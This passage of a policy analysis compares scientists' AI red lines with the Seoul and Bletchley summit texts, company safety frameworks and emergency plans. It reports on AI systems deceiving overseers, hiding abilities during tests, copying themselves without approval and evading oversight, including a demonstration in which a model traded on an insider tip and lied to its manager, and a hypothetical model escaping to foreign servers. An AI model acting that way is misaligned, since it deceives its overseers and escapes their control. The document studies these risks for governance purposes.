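This timing suits scientists who want attention, because journalists look for comment just before a summit and ministers are about to speak on the subject. It works badly for changing an agreed text, which officials try to finish days or weeks earlier. The Beijing and Venice meetings fell well away from any summit, which left more time for private persuasion.

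The Ditchley statement came too late for the Bletchley summit, but it could still reach the next one, held in Seoul more than six months later. The British were planning follow-up meetings every six months, according to Milligan and Deutsch, so scientists had reason to expect another chance soon. At Seoul, ministers and companies considered which AI risks would be too severe to accept.

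## Red lines and severe-risk thresholds

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 and the ministers who met in Seoul that May worried about many of the same abilities in AI systems, such as helping people make weapons or copying themselves without permission. But the scientists wanted nobody to build a system that crosses certain lines, while the ministers wanted to find the point at which a system needs safeguards.

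### A ban, and a trigger for safeguards

A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, whatever the benefits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by the Beijing group, lists five, each as a flat prohibition. The group called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it at later dialogues. To stop anyone from developing or deploying a system that breaches a line, the statement proposes an international audit of each country's rules, with access to global markets depending on the result.

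The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) defines a severe-risk threshold in paragraph 1.2 as the level at which a model's risk would be severe without appropriate mitigations. Mitigations are safeguards that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or guarding its files against theft. An assessor therefore asks how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. If the harm would be severe, the developer needs good safeguards, but can go on training and selling the model once it has them.

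The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The ministers, in their separate statement, did not specify what a developer should do in that case. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, drew the same contrast in the UK government's press release, saying that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would set "thresholds where risks become severe".

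Not everyone at the time distinguished between the terms. Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Commenting on the companies' thresholds, she told Computer Weekly that international agreement on the "red lines" was vital.

### A model that could design a pathogen but refuses

Suppose a developer trains a model capable of helping a novice design a dangerous pathogen, but also trains it to refuse every such request. Skilled testers try for months to get it to answer, but fail.

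Under the Seoul definition, this model is above the threshold because without its refusals it would give serious help to someone planning an attack. The refusals are the mitigation, and if they are good enough, the developer can release the model.

The Beijing answer depends on how one reads the red line on weapons. The scientists wrote that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, this also permits a model that always refuses, because such a model doesn't increase anyone's ability to design them.

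*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues at two Beijing research centres, argues for a stricter reading, in which a red line should hold even when an AI system's internal mechanisms fail. A trained refusal is an internal mechanism, so on this reading the developer would need a barrier outside the model or would have to ensure that the model never acquired the knowledge.

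The refusals also protect people only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warns that users may remove the safeguards from a model that its developer has published or that someone has stolen. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants at Bletchley said that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous. If the developer in the example published the weights, the model would cross the Beijing line as soon as someone removed the refusals. Under the Seoul definition, refusals that anyone can remove would no longer be an appropriate mitigation, and the developer would need a better one, most likely keeping the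 weights private.

It is also hard to know whether a model refuses reliably. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) worked with the company Faculty AI to attack the safeguards of several language models. Basic prompting broke them immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, but a safeguard that withstands current attacks may still fail against new ones.

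The two approaches differ much more clearly over cyberattacks. The scientists wrote that no AI system should be "able to" carry out a seriously damaging attack autonomously. A model that could do this but always refuses would still cross the red line, while its developer could proceed under a severe-risk threshold. The red lines on replication and deception also cover what a system is able to do.

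Banning an ability means giving up its good uses as well. A model that can break into a computer network can also help the network's owners secure it. Anthropic made this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), an early company policy built on thresholds. It expected its more dangerous models to bring greater benefits too, and wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models". The case for a ban is strongest where a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, since even a very good safeguard sometimes fails. The choice between a red line and a threshold therefore depends largely on how much one trusts safeguards and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

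### The five red lines beside the Seoul paragraphs

In paragraph 1.2 the ministers introduced the threshold for severe risk and listed things an assessor might consider, including a model's capabilities, its safeguards, its foreseeable uses and how many people it will reach. A model could therefore be above the threshold in one setting and below it in another. In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 they gave examples of severe risks, which the table compares with the Beijing list. The grades, on the uptake scale from 0 to 4, are for the dangers the scientists named, while the prohibitions get 0 in every row.

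| Beijing red line | Closest Seoul wording | Missing from Seoul | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Autonomous replication and adaptation without human approval (1.4) | Self-improvement, and building new systems of equal or greater ability | 2 for replication, 0 for improvement |
| Power seeking | None | The whole item | 0 |
| Assisting weapon development | Meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons (1.3) | Nuclear weapons, and help to states | 2 |
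| Cyberattacks | None | The whole item | 0 |
| Deception | Manipulation and deception as ways to evade human oversight (1.4) | Misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | 2 |

The highest grade is a 2 because the ministers only "recognize" that these abilities could pose severe risks.

The scientists' wording on weapons covers all weapons of mass destruction and anyone who might design them. The ministers' wording covers only chemical and biological weapons and non-state actors such as terrorist groups, but it goes beyond design to include production, acquisition, use and "means of delivery". It doesn't address what governments themselves might do with AI. The ministers probably took some of their language from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which they cite in the next sentence. The Council adopted that resolution in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction and their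 means of delivery away from non-state actors.

The scientists' last red line, on deception, forbids a system from consistently causing its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four. If a model can hide its abilities during a test, nobody can tell whether it has crossed the other lines. The ministers treated deception more generally, as one of several ways a model might escape oversight, alongside getting round its safeguards. They wrote of a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, but for weapons they wrote only of a capability. The distinction makes sense because a terrorist who uses a model supplies the bad intention, while a model that evades oversight on its own must have some tendency to do so.

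The omission of cyberattacks is surprising. The British hosts' *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had named them alongside biological attacks as a main concern for Bletchley. In the run-up to Seoul, British testers had tried publicly available models on cyber tasks, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. The ministers gave no reason for the omission, but chemical and biological weapons may have been easier to agree on, since most countries already accept treaties that ban them and no comparable treaty bans cyberattacks. The ministers' examples weren't a closed list, so a later threshold could have included cyberattacks. The scientists have since given the subject more weight. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports their warning, at the fifth dialogue, that societies were unprepared for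 AI-enabled cyber threats.

Power seeking was absent at Seoul, as it was from the final Bletchley Declaration, although a leaked draft of the declaration had included it. The idea was contentious even among the experts that governments consulted. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for Bletchley, described how AI systems might gain control over military or financial systems. Officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage reproduced in the forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*.

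The Beijing wording is also hard to turn into a test. The scientists wrote that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". But an AI agent told to make money will try to gain resources, and people will disagree about how much is undue. By contrast, a tester can check fairly directly whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

Zeng and colleagues object to the Beijing list as a whole, calling it "somewhat ad hoc" because the scientists did not derive its five red lines from a theory of how AI causes a catastrophe. They start instead from a sequence in which an event triggers a failure, the AI system begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. They think red lines should block the triggers, let people react quickly to a failure, or slow the spread. They derive four rules from this sequence, under which an AI system must not bypass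 human oversight, help anyone target people on a mass scale without their consent, rewrite the operating rules of infrastructure such as power grids, or do independent research on technologies that endanger humanity.

They fit all five Beijing lines under these rules, putting both deception and power seeking under oversight. If that is right, the ministers covered part of power seeking when they wrote about systems that evade human oversight. But a system could also gain a lot of influence openly, by being so useful that people keep giving it more to run. The objection applies at least as well to Seoul, where the ministers gave examples of severe risk but no principle for deciding what else belongs on the list.

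### "Approval and assistance" and "approval or permission"

The scientists and the ministers used the most similar wording about AI systems that copy themselves. The scientists ruled out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ministers were concerned about autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission".

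The small difference between the endings changes what a developer may do. Approval and permission mean nearly the same thing, so under the Seoul wording a person's clear approval is enough. The scientists also asked for assistance, so a person has to take part. If an engineer tells a model to train its own successor and goes home for the weekend, the Seoul wording raises no concern, because the engineer has approved the work. But the model has crossed the Beijing red line, because it is doing the work without assistance.

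Requiring human assistance keeps a person involved at the pace people work, and would prevent an AI system from improving itself faster than anyone can follow. It would also rule out much of the automation that makes AI research cheaper. The ministers' version would allow that automation, but it gives little protection against a person who approves something without understanding it.

### Where the replication wording came from

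Both phrases include the words "without explicit human approval", which the scientists used ten weeks before Seoul. This suggests that the scientists influenced the ministers, although the other half of the ministers' phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation", is a technical term that was already in use.

The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from METR, which was called ARC Evals until late 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges in the outside world. Adaptation matters because a copy on a rented server won't last long if it can't pay for the server or respond when an administrator notices it. In a post called *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an ARC Evals researcher tried to describe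 the point at which these abilities would become dangerous. The group had judged the risk from particular existing systems to be low because those systems failed at too many simple tasks.

Several organisations were using similar language before the Beijing meeting.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | "autonomous replication in the lab" |
| October 2023 | UK government paper on safety processes | "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
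| December 2023 | METR's paper | "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute's approach to testing | Systems that "create copies of themselves online" |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" |

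Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on its policy, which links to an earlier version of METR's paper. British officials used the full term in print more than four months before the Beijing meeting and explained that it meant a model could copy and run itself on other computers. The British institute also worked with METR on demonstrations for Bletchley. In one, researchers told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned the scam, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an email account to send it from.

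Most of the rest of paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 also had precedents in earlier documents. Anthropic divided catastrophic risk into misuse and "autonomy and replication", and the British introduction to Bletchley divided it into misuse and loss of control. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before Bletchley, defined a class of powerful models by their potential to help with weapons, enable cyberattacks or evade human oversight through deception. Apollo Research, a partner of the British institute, demonstrated deception by a model at Bletchley. It put a language model in charge of a simulated stock portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied when its manager asked about the trade.

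The idea of a threshold also comes from this earlier work. The UK government's paper on safety processes described developers that set risk thresholds in advance and commit to particular safeguards at each one. The Beijing scientists mentioned capability thresholds only as a trigger for registering a model with the authorities.

The same organisations may also have influenced the scientists. A month before the Beijing meeting, the AI Safety Institute announced that it would test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people or create AI models more capable than themselves. All three abilities are on the Beijing list. The groups also overlapped, since Bengio and Paul Christiano, a co-author of METR's paper, reviewed the British discussion paper for Bletchley. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's institute in April 2024, a month before Seoul.

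The four shared words may have come from Beijing, since neither the British definition of autonomous replication and adaptation nor Anthropic's test for replication contains a condition about human approval. A drafter might also have added them independently, because companies copy their own models all the time and any careful official would have wanted to exclude authorised copying. The British paper had expressed a similar idea, describing a model that uses its capabilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want.

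A common source therefore better explains the choice of dangers and the technical term. The approval condition is the best evidence of direct influence in the severe-risk paragraphs, but it is only suggestive without a dated draft.

### Concordia AI's call for red lines at Seoul

Brian Tse raised the Beijing red lines at the ministers' session in Seoul. He is the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and was one of ten academic and civil society organisations at the summit. Tse told the ministers that countries urgently needed to agree on red lines, which he described as risks that "may be intolerable to the international community". He cited the five lines from the Beijing dialogue and named deception and autonomous replication.

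Tse combined red lines with thresholds. He wanted countries to define the lines together and then test AI systems continuously, through an international network, for signs that one was approaching a line. If a system crossed an agreed risk threshold, it would trigger a response prepared in advance, such as compulsory safety research and closer human oversight until the developer had proved the system safe. The scientists took a similar approach in Venice four months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. It also added early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be near a line and needs stricter checks.

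Tse also told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for problems such as weak cybersecurity. This mattered because a network to warn of approaching red lines anywhere in the world would have to include China, which did not sign the ministerial statement.

His speech is unlikely to have changed that statement, since the ministers adopted it on the day they met. The speech could have influenced what they did next, because they had left setting the thresholds for later.

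### The promise of proposals before the French summit

In paragraph W3 of their statement, the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society before the French summit to identify the thresholds at which risk becomes severe and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready in less than nine months.

Testing a model's capabilities and judging the risk they pose are related tasks, but they need different evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model can guide a novice through the steps of making a virus. To judge the risk, someone also has to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much harm they would do.

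British officials had already written, in their paper on safety processes, that a usable threshold should rest on specific observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. The ministers' terms don't meet this standard, because two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model would "meaningfully assist" a terrorist. The officials also suggested setting a lower "buffer" threshold, because a model's abilities can jump between tests.

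Eight months before Seoul, Anthropic had given more exact definitions. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It counted a model as showing early signs of autonomous replication if the model succeeded at 50% of a set list of tasks. These figures are debatable, but other people can check them. The ministers would have needed similarly exact definitions to fulfil their plan.

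Governments did not produce a shared definition of severe risk in time for the Paris summit. The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024, but the statement governments adopted in Paris contains none. The American government no longer had its own definition either, because President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order three weeks before the summit.

The European Union, which had joined the Seoul statement, has since gone further than the ministers did. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. EU negotiators agreed on that figure in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, so it did not result from the promise made there. The figure measures only the amount of computation used in training, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly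 in what they can do.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to what the ministers had planned. Developers of the most powerful models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks, which the ministers left out; and harmful manipulation. An appendix also lists power-seeking among the tendencies that a developer should consider. This time the link to the dialogues is documented, because Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter.

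The code still uses thresholds. For each risk, a developer defines tiers based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer then decides what level of risk is acceptable and goes ahead only if the model's risk stays within that level. The Commission did not set the tiers, so two companies may set them differently.

A California law enacted in September 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. As in the EU code, these abilities trigger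 duties for the developer, but the law does not forbid building a model that has them.

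## Proof of safety and outside evaluation

A red line or threshold has no effect until somebody decides whether a model has crossed it. The scientists wanted developers to prove to a regulator that their models had not crossed one. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments left most of that judgement to the companies and took a modest role in getting outsiders to test models as well.

### Who has to prove what

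Nobody can yet predict with confidence everything a large AI model will do, so the burden of proof matters when the evidence is unclear. A developer can release a model while experts argue about its safety if a regulator must show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must show that it is safe.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers at each of their first three meetings. At Ditchley they asked developers to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system would not cross red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The check during training matters because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, long before selling it. The Chinese version of the statement, which CHAI published alongside the English, is stricter because developers "must" give regulators this proof to obtain their approval, where the English has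 "should". Stuart Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

The Ditchley group also wanted developers to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. A company whose predictions turn out wrong has shown that it doesn't understand its own model, even if the model passes the tests.

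In Beijing the scientists gave examples of the evidence a developer might offer: rigorous empirical evaluations (tests of what a model does), quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A quantitative guarantee puts a limit on the probability of failure, for example less than one in a million uses. A mathematical proof shows that a system cannot break a rule as long as certain assumptions hold, but a rule like "never help anyone design a weapon" would be very hard to write in mathematical form. The scientists joined the three with "or", so a developer could have met the Beijing standard with good enough tests. Six months later, in Venice, they decided that tests were not enough for the most capable models.

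### The difference between a test and a safety case

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to train or deploy. The scientists in Venice asked for a "high-confidence" safety case, which they described as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. IDAIS presents this as common practice in other engineering fields where failures can kill people.

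Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot copy itself to another computer without permission. Testers give the model 100 chances to do it, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate were *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^100, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3%. The test gives reasonable confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%, and a popular model might get millions of chances. The result may also not hold if the model has better tools or if it failed on purpose.

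In a safety case, the developer would use this test as one piece of evidence. It might argue that the model lacks the ability to copy itself, with evidence that the testers tried hard to elicit it and that the model was not hiding it. It might also argue that even with that ability the model would fail, because it has no access to its own weights and a monitoring system would block the transfer. It would list its assumptions, such as that customers cannot connect the model to a service that rents out servers. A reviewer could then challenge each step separately.

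Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the first of these an inability argument and the second a control argument. Developers can also make an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This is probably the hardest to support with tests, since a deceptive model would behave well while people were watching.

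The Venice group wanted safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to cover the company, including its incentives and lines of accountability, as well as the model. A monitoring system gives little protection if the manager who has to act on its alarms earns a bonus for releasing on time.

The main difficulty with this demand is that nobody may be able to meet it. The scientists wrote in Venice that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. If they were right, requiring a high-confidence safety case would in practice ban models above a certain capability until the science improved. Russell's "full stop" suggests that he would accept this. Governments that want their companies to stay competitive might not, and could come under pressure to approve weak safety cases.

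### Venice's assurance framework, step by step

The scientists wanted the strictness of the checks to rise with a model's abilities. For one model, their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests whether the model has reached an early-warning threshold, and so might be close to a red line. If it has not, limited testing is enough.
2. If the model is above a threshold, the developer writes a high-confidence safety case.
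3. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before deployment. They get the access to staff, systems and records that they need to do so.
4. For a model above a threshold, the state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.
5. Once the model is in use, automated run-time checks test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and safely shut the model down if someone uses it in a setting the case did not cover.
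6. The developer and the authorities continue to monitor the model's behaviour, record incidents and track its use in critical systems.

In the copying example, a customer might connect the model to a server-rental service after release. The developer had assumed this could not happen, so the run-time check should stop the model until somebody writes a new safety case. The scientists also wanted monitoring because AI systems will increasingly deal with each other, and tests of a single model may not reveal what happens when many interact.

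The Venice scheme is more detailed than the Ditchley proposal but less firm about requiring approval. The scientists wrote at Ditchley that developers "should" satisfy regulators. In Venice they wrote that states "should" mandate audits but only "could" require experts to approve a safety case. They also asked states to recognise each other's frameworks, which would save a developer from proving the same thing separately in every country.

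### From "safety testing" to "credible external evaluations"

The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through safety testing and evaluations. The scientists agree that developers should do this work. But the declaration does not say whom developers must convince, or what should happen if a system does badly in the tests.

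The smaller group that met the next day, without China, went further. In the UK government's statement on safety testing, governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after deployment. The UK government (2023) described this in a press release that day as a move away from leaving responsibility for determining safety "solely with the companies". That description was fair, although the statement still left developers to devise and conduct safety tests.

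At Seoul, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations". The first words are almost the same as in the Bletchley statement, but "promoting" evaluations is a weaker commitment than "seeing that" they happen. The ministers also limited the role to models that could pose severe risks, and dropped the point about testing before and after deployment. But 17 more countries accepted the idea, and the evaluations now had to be "credible", a word the ministers did not define.

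| Text | Wording | Did China's government agree? | Grade for outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "safety testing", "evaluations" | Yes | 1 |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" | No | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | "promoting credible external evaluations" | No | 2 |

China's government thus agreed only to the text that does not mention outsiders, although Chinese scientists had called for independent audits at Ditchley.

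An outside evaluation can also be much less thorough than an audit. An evaluator who can only use the finished model sees how it responds, while an auditor with access to staff and records can find out how the company tested it and whether managers ignored a bad result. None of the government texts from Bletchley and Seoul mentions audits or safety cases. Unless the law requires it, even access to the model depends on the company's goodwill. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, given that several developers had yet to provide the access they had promised. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

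### What the companies promised at Seoul

The UK government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with a list of the companies that had agreed to them. The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and three parts of it matter most for proof of safety.

Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

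Under Paragraph IV, a company may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after its safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can achieve this. "Commit" is as firm as any verb in the summit texts, but the promise has no date and only the company applies it, so it is a strong 3 on the uptake scale.

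Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I) and explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks, their frameworks and their compliance (paragraph VIII). A company that involves no outsiders can therefore satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so. The introduction is firmer. In it, companies affirm a commitment to current best practices, including external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses.

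A company therefore chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. At Ditchley, the scientists had wanted a regulator to make the final judgement. The companies also kept the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs if they publicly explained why. The leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration only "note" the commitments.

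### How far the companies complied

The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit. Nine days after it opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. The December update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) gives the same number. By then there were twenty signatories, so eight had not kept their promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents, but these were not frameworks for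 severe risks from frontier models.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories are among the six. However, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), seventeen Chinese companies adopted a separate set of voluntary commitments in 2024, which included setting baselines for safety risk.

Some of the published frameworks left out elements the companies had agreed to at Seoul. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore published a rule for when they would stop developing a model.

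Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the same twelve frameworks in more detail, scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

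The frameworks were particularly weak on proof of safety. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to get round them. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Only OpenAI and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, described any process for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse, and both made it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

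The standard behind these scores is much stricter than the one at Seoul, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that. Third-party reviews could settle whether companies follow their frameworks, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning them.

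### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic's policy had been the model for many of the others. It included a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for more capable models became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had.

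Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite added that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Both arguments could be right, but they undermine a promise that was meant to hold even when it became hard to keep. The change may not break the Seoul commitments, because Anthropic published its reasons, as the clause on changing approaches requires.

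The new policy is stronger on outside review. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and has rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. That makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but Anthropic can still change the arrangement because it sets the policy itself. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

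The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if leading companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades, the highest of which was a C+, partly reflect its own standards. It also acknowledged progress and praised OpenAI's use of external testers.

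Some voluntary promises are now legally binding. The California law of 2025 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because each company is judged against its own framework, a vague framework is harder to violate. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. This requirement is closer to the Ditchley idea of answering to a regulator than anything governments agreed at Bletchley or Seoul.

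### Whether any of this came from the dialogues

The link between company policies and the Seoul commitments on thresholds and halting is better documented than any link to the dialogues. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the commitments to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. METR had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, a month before the scientists met at Ditchley. In Venice, the scientists acknowledged that their own early-warning thresholds built on these company policies.

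The wording on external evaluations came from the Bletchley statement on safety testing, which the British hosts issued two days after the Ditchley statement. The scientists had asked for third-party audits, but other groups were also calling for testing before release, and the two statements share no distinctive phrase. The Venice statement came too late to affect the Bletchley or Seoul summits.

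The scientists' most characteristic proposal was that developers should prove safety to a regulator before they proceed. The Bletchley and Seoul texts did not include it. Its grade is 1 because governments addressed safety testing but not the burden of proof. The EU code, which Bengio helped to draft, is a more plausible route for the scientists' influence. Russell and Yi Zeng, two dialogue participants who signed the Ditchley statement, now also sit on the seven-member panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute.

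Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the Seoul signatory whose chief executive had also signed the Beijing statement, still had not published a safety framework as of June 2026.

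## Emergency preparedness and the network of safety institutes

Developers write safety cases to prevent accidents. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 also wanted governments to prepare for accidents that happen anyway. By then governments had announced a network of AI safety institutes, but its members compare ways of testing models, which is different work from responding to an emergency.

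### What the scientists proposed in Venice

Under the Venice proposal, each state would create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would write a global contingency plan together. In their IDAIS statement, the scientists also called for an international body where the authorities would meet and agree on registration, disclosure, incident reporting and tripwires.

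The scientists did not define these terms, so this report uses their usual meanings. Registration means a developer tells the authority which powerful models it is building, and disclosure means it shares what it knows about their abilities and risks. Incident reporting means telling the authority when something goes wrong. A tripwire is a condition that people agree on in advance and that triggers a set response. For example, a company might agree to stop a test if the model gets onto the internet.

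The scientists wanted states to agree on these measures "regardless of their development timescale", because they could not say whether very advanced systems would arrive within decades or almost immediately. The preparations are also fairly cheap, so even a government that doubts the more alarming forecasts can decide whom to call in an emergency and what that person may order a company to do.

The international body would also have helped to audit each country's AI safety rules and make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures. Over time it could have enforced them, for instance by making access to markets depend on compliance. In the version of the statement that Noema printed, the auditing is only "eventual". In both versions, the scientists were proposing the beginnings of an international regulator as well as an emergency service, and governments would probably accept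 the emergency service much more readily.

### One emergency under the Venice plan

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies itself to rented servers in another country.

The company and its national authority have already agreed on a tripwire that requires the company to stop all its tests and report within a few hours if a model under test reaches any outside computer. The engineers on duty therefore don't have to judge whether the event is serious enough to stop. The authority knows about the model and what it can do because the company registered it and disclosed its test results.

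The authority cannot switch off servers abroad. It looks up its counterpart in the global contingency plan, calls it, and passes on any information that could help find the copies. The second authority orders the hosting company to shut the servers down under its own country's law. Meanwhile, the international body warns the other members in case the model has reached them too. After the emergency, experts work out what failed and revise the body's list of recommended practices.

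The scientists set no deadline for reports and did not say how severe an incident must be before one country warns another, or who could put the plan into effect. The call between the two authorities is probably the weakest point. If the countries are rivals, the government making the call has to admit that one of its leading companies has lost control of a model, which reveals roughly what the model can do. To address this, the scientists asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over AI capabilities, but they did not explain how to keep the two apart when the same information matters for both.

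### From the Seoul statement to San Francisco

The idea of the institute network is older than the Venice statement. The leaders who adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024 declared their ambition for an international network "among key partners", according to the text published by South Korea's presidential office. US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced the launch of the network during the summit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024).

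If either influenced the other, the summits influenced the scientists. In Venice, the scientists wrote that states had set up safety institutes "thanks to these summits", asked governments to fund the institutes properly, and then said that states had to go further.

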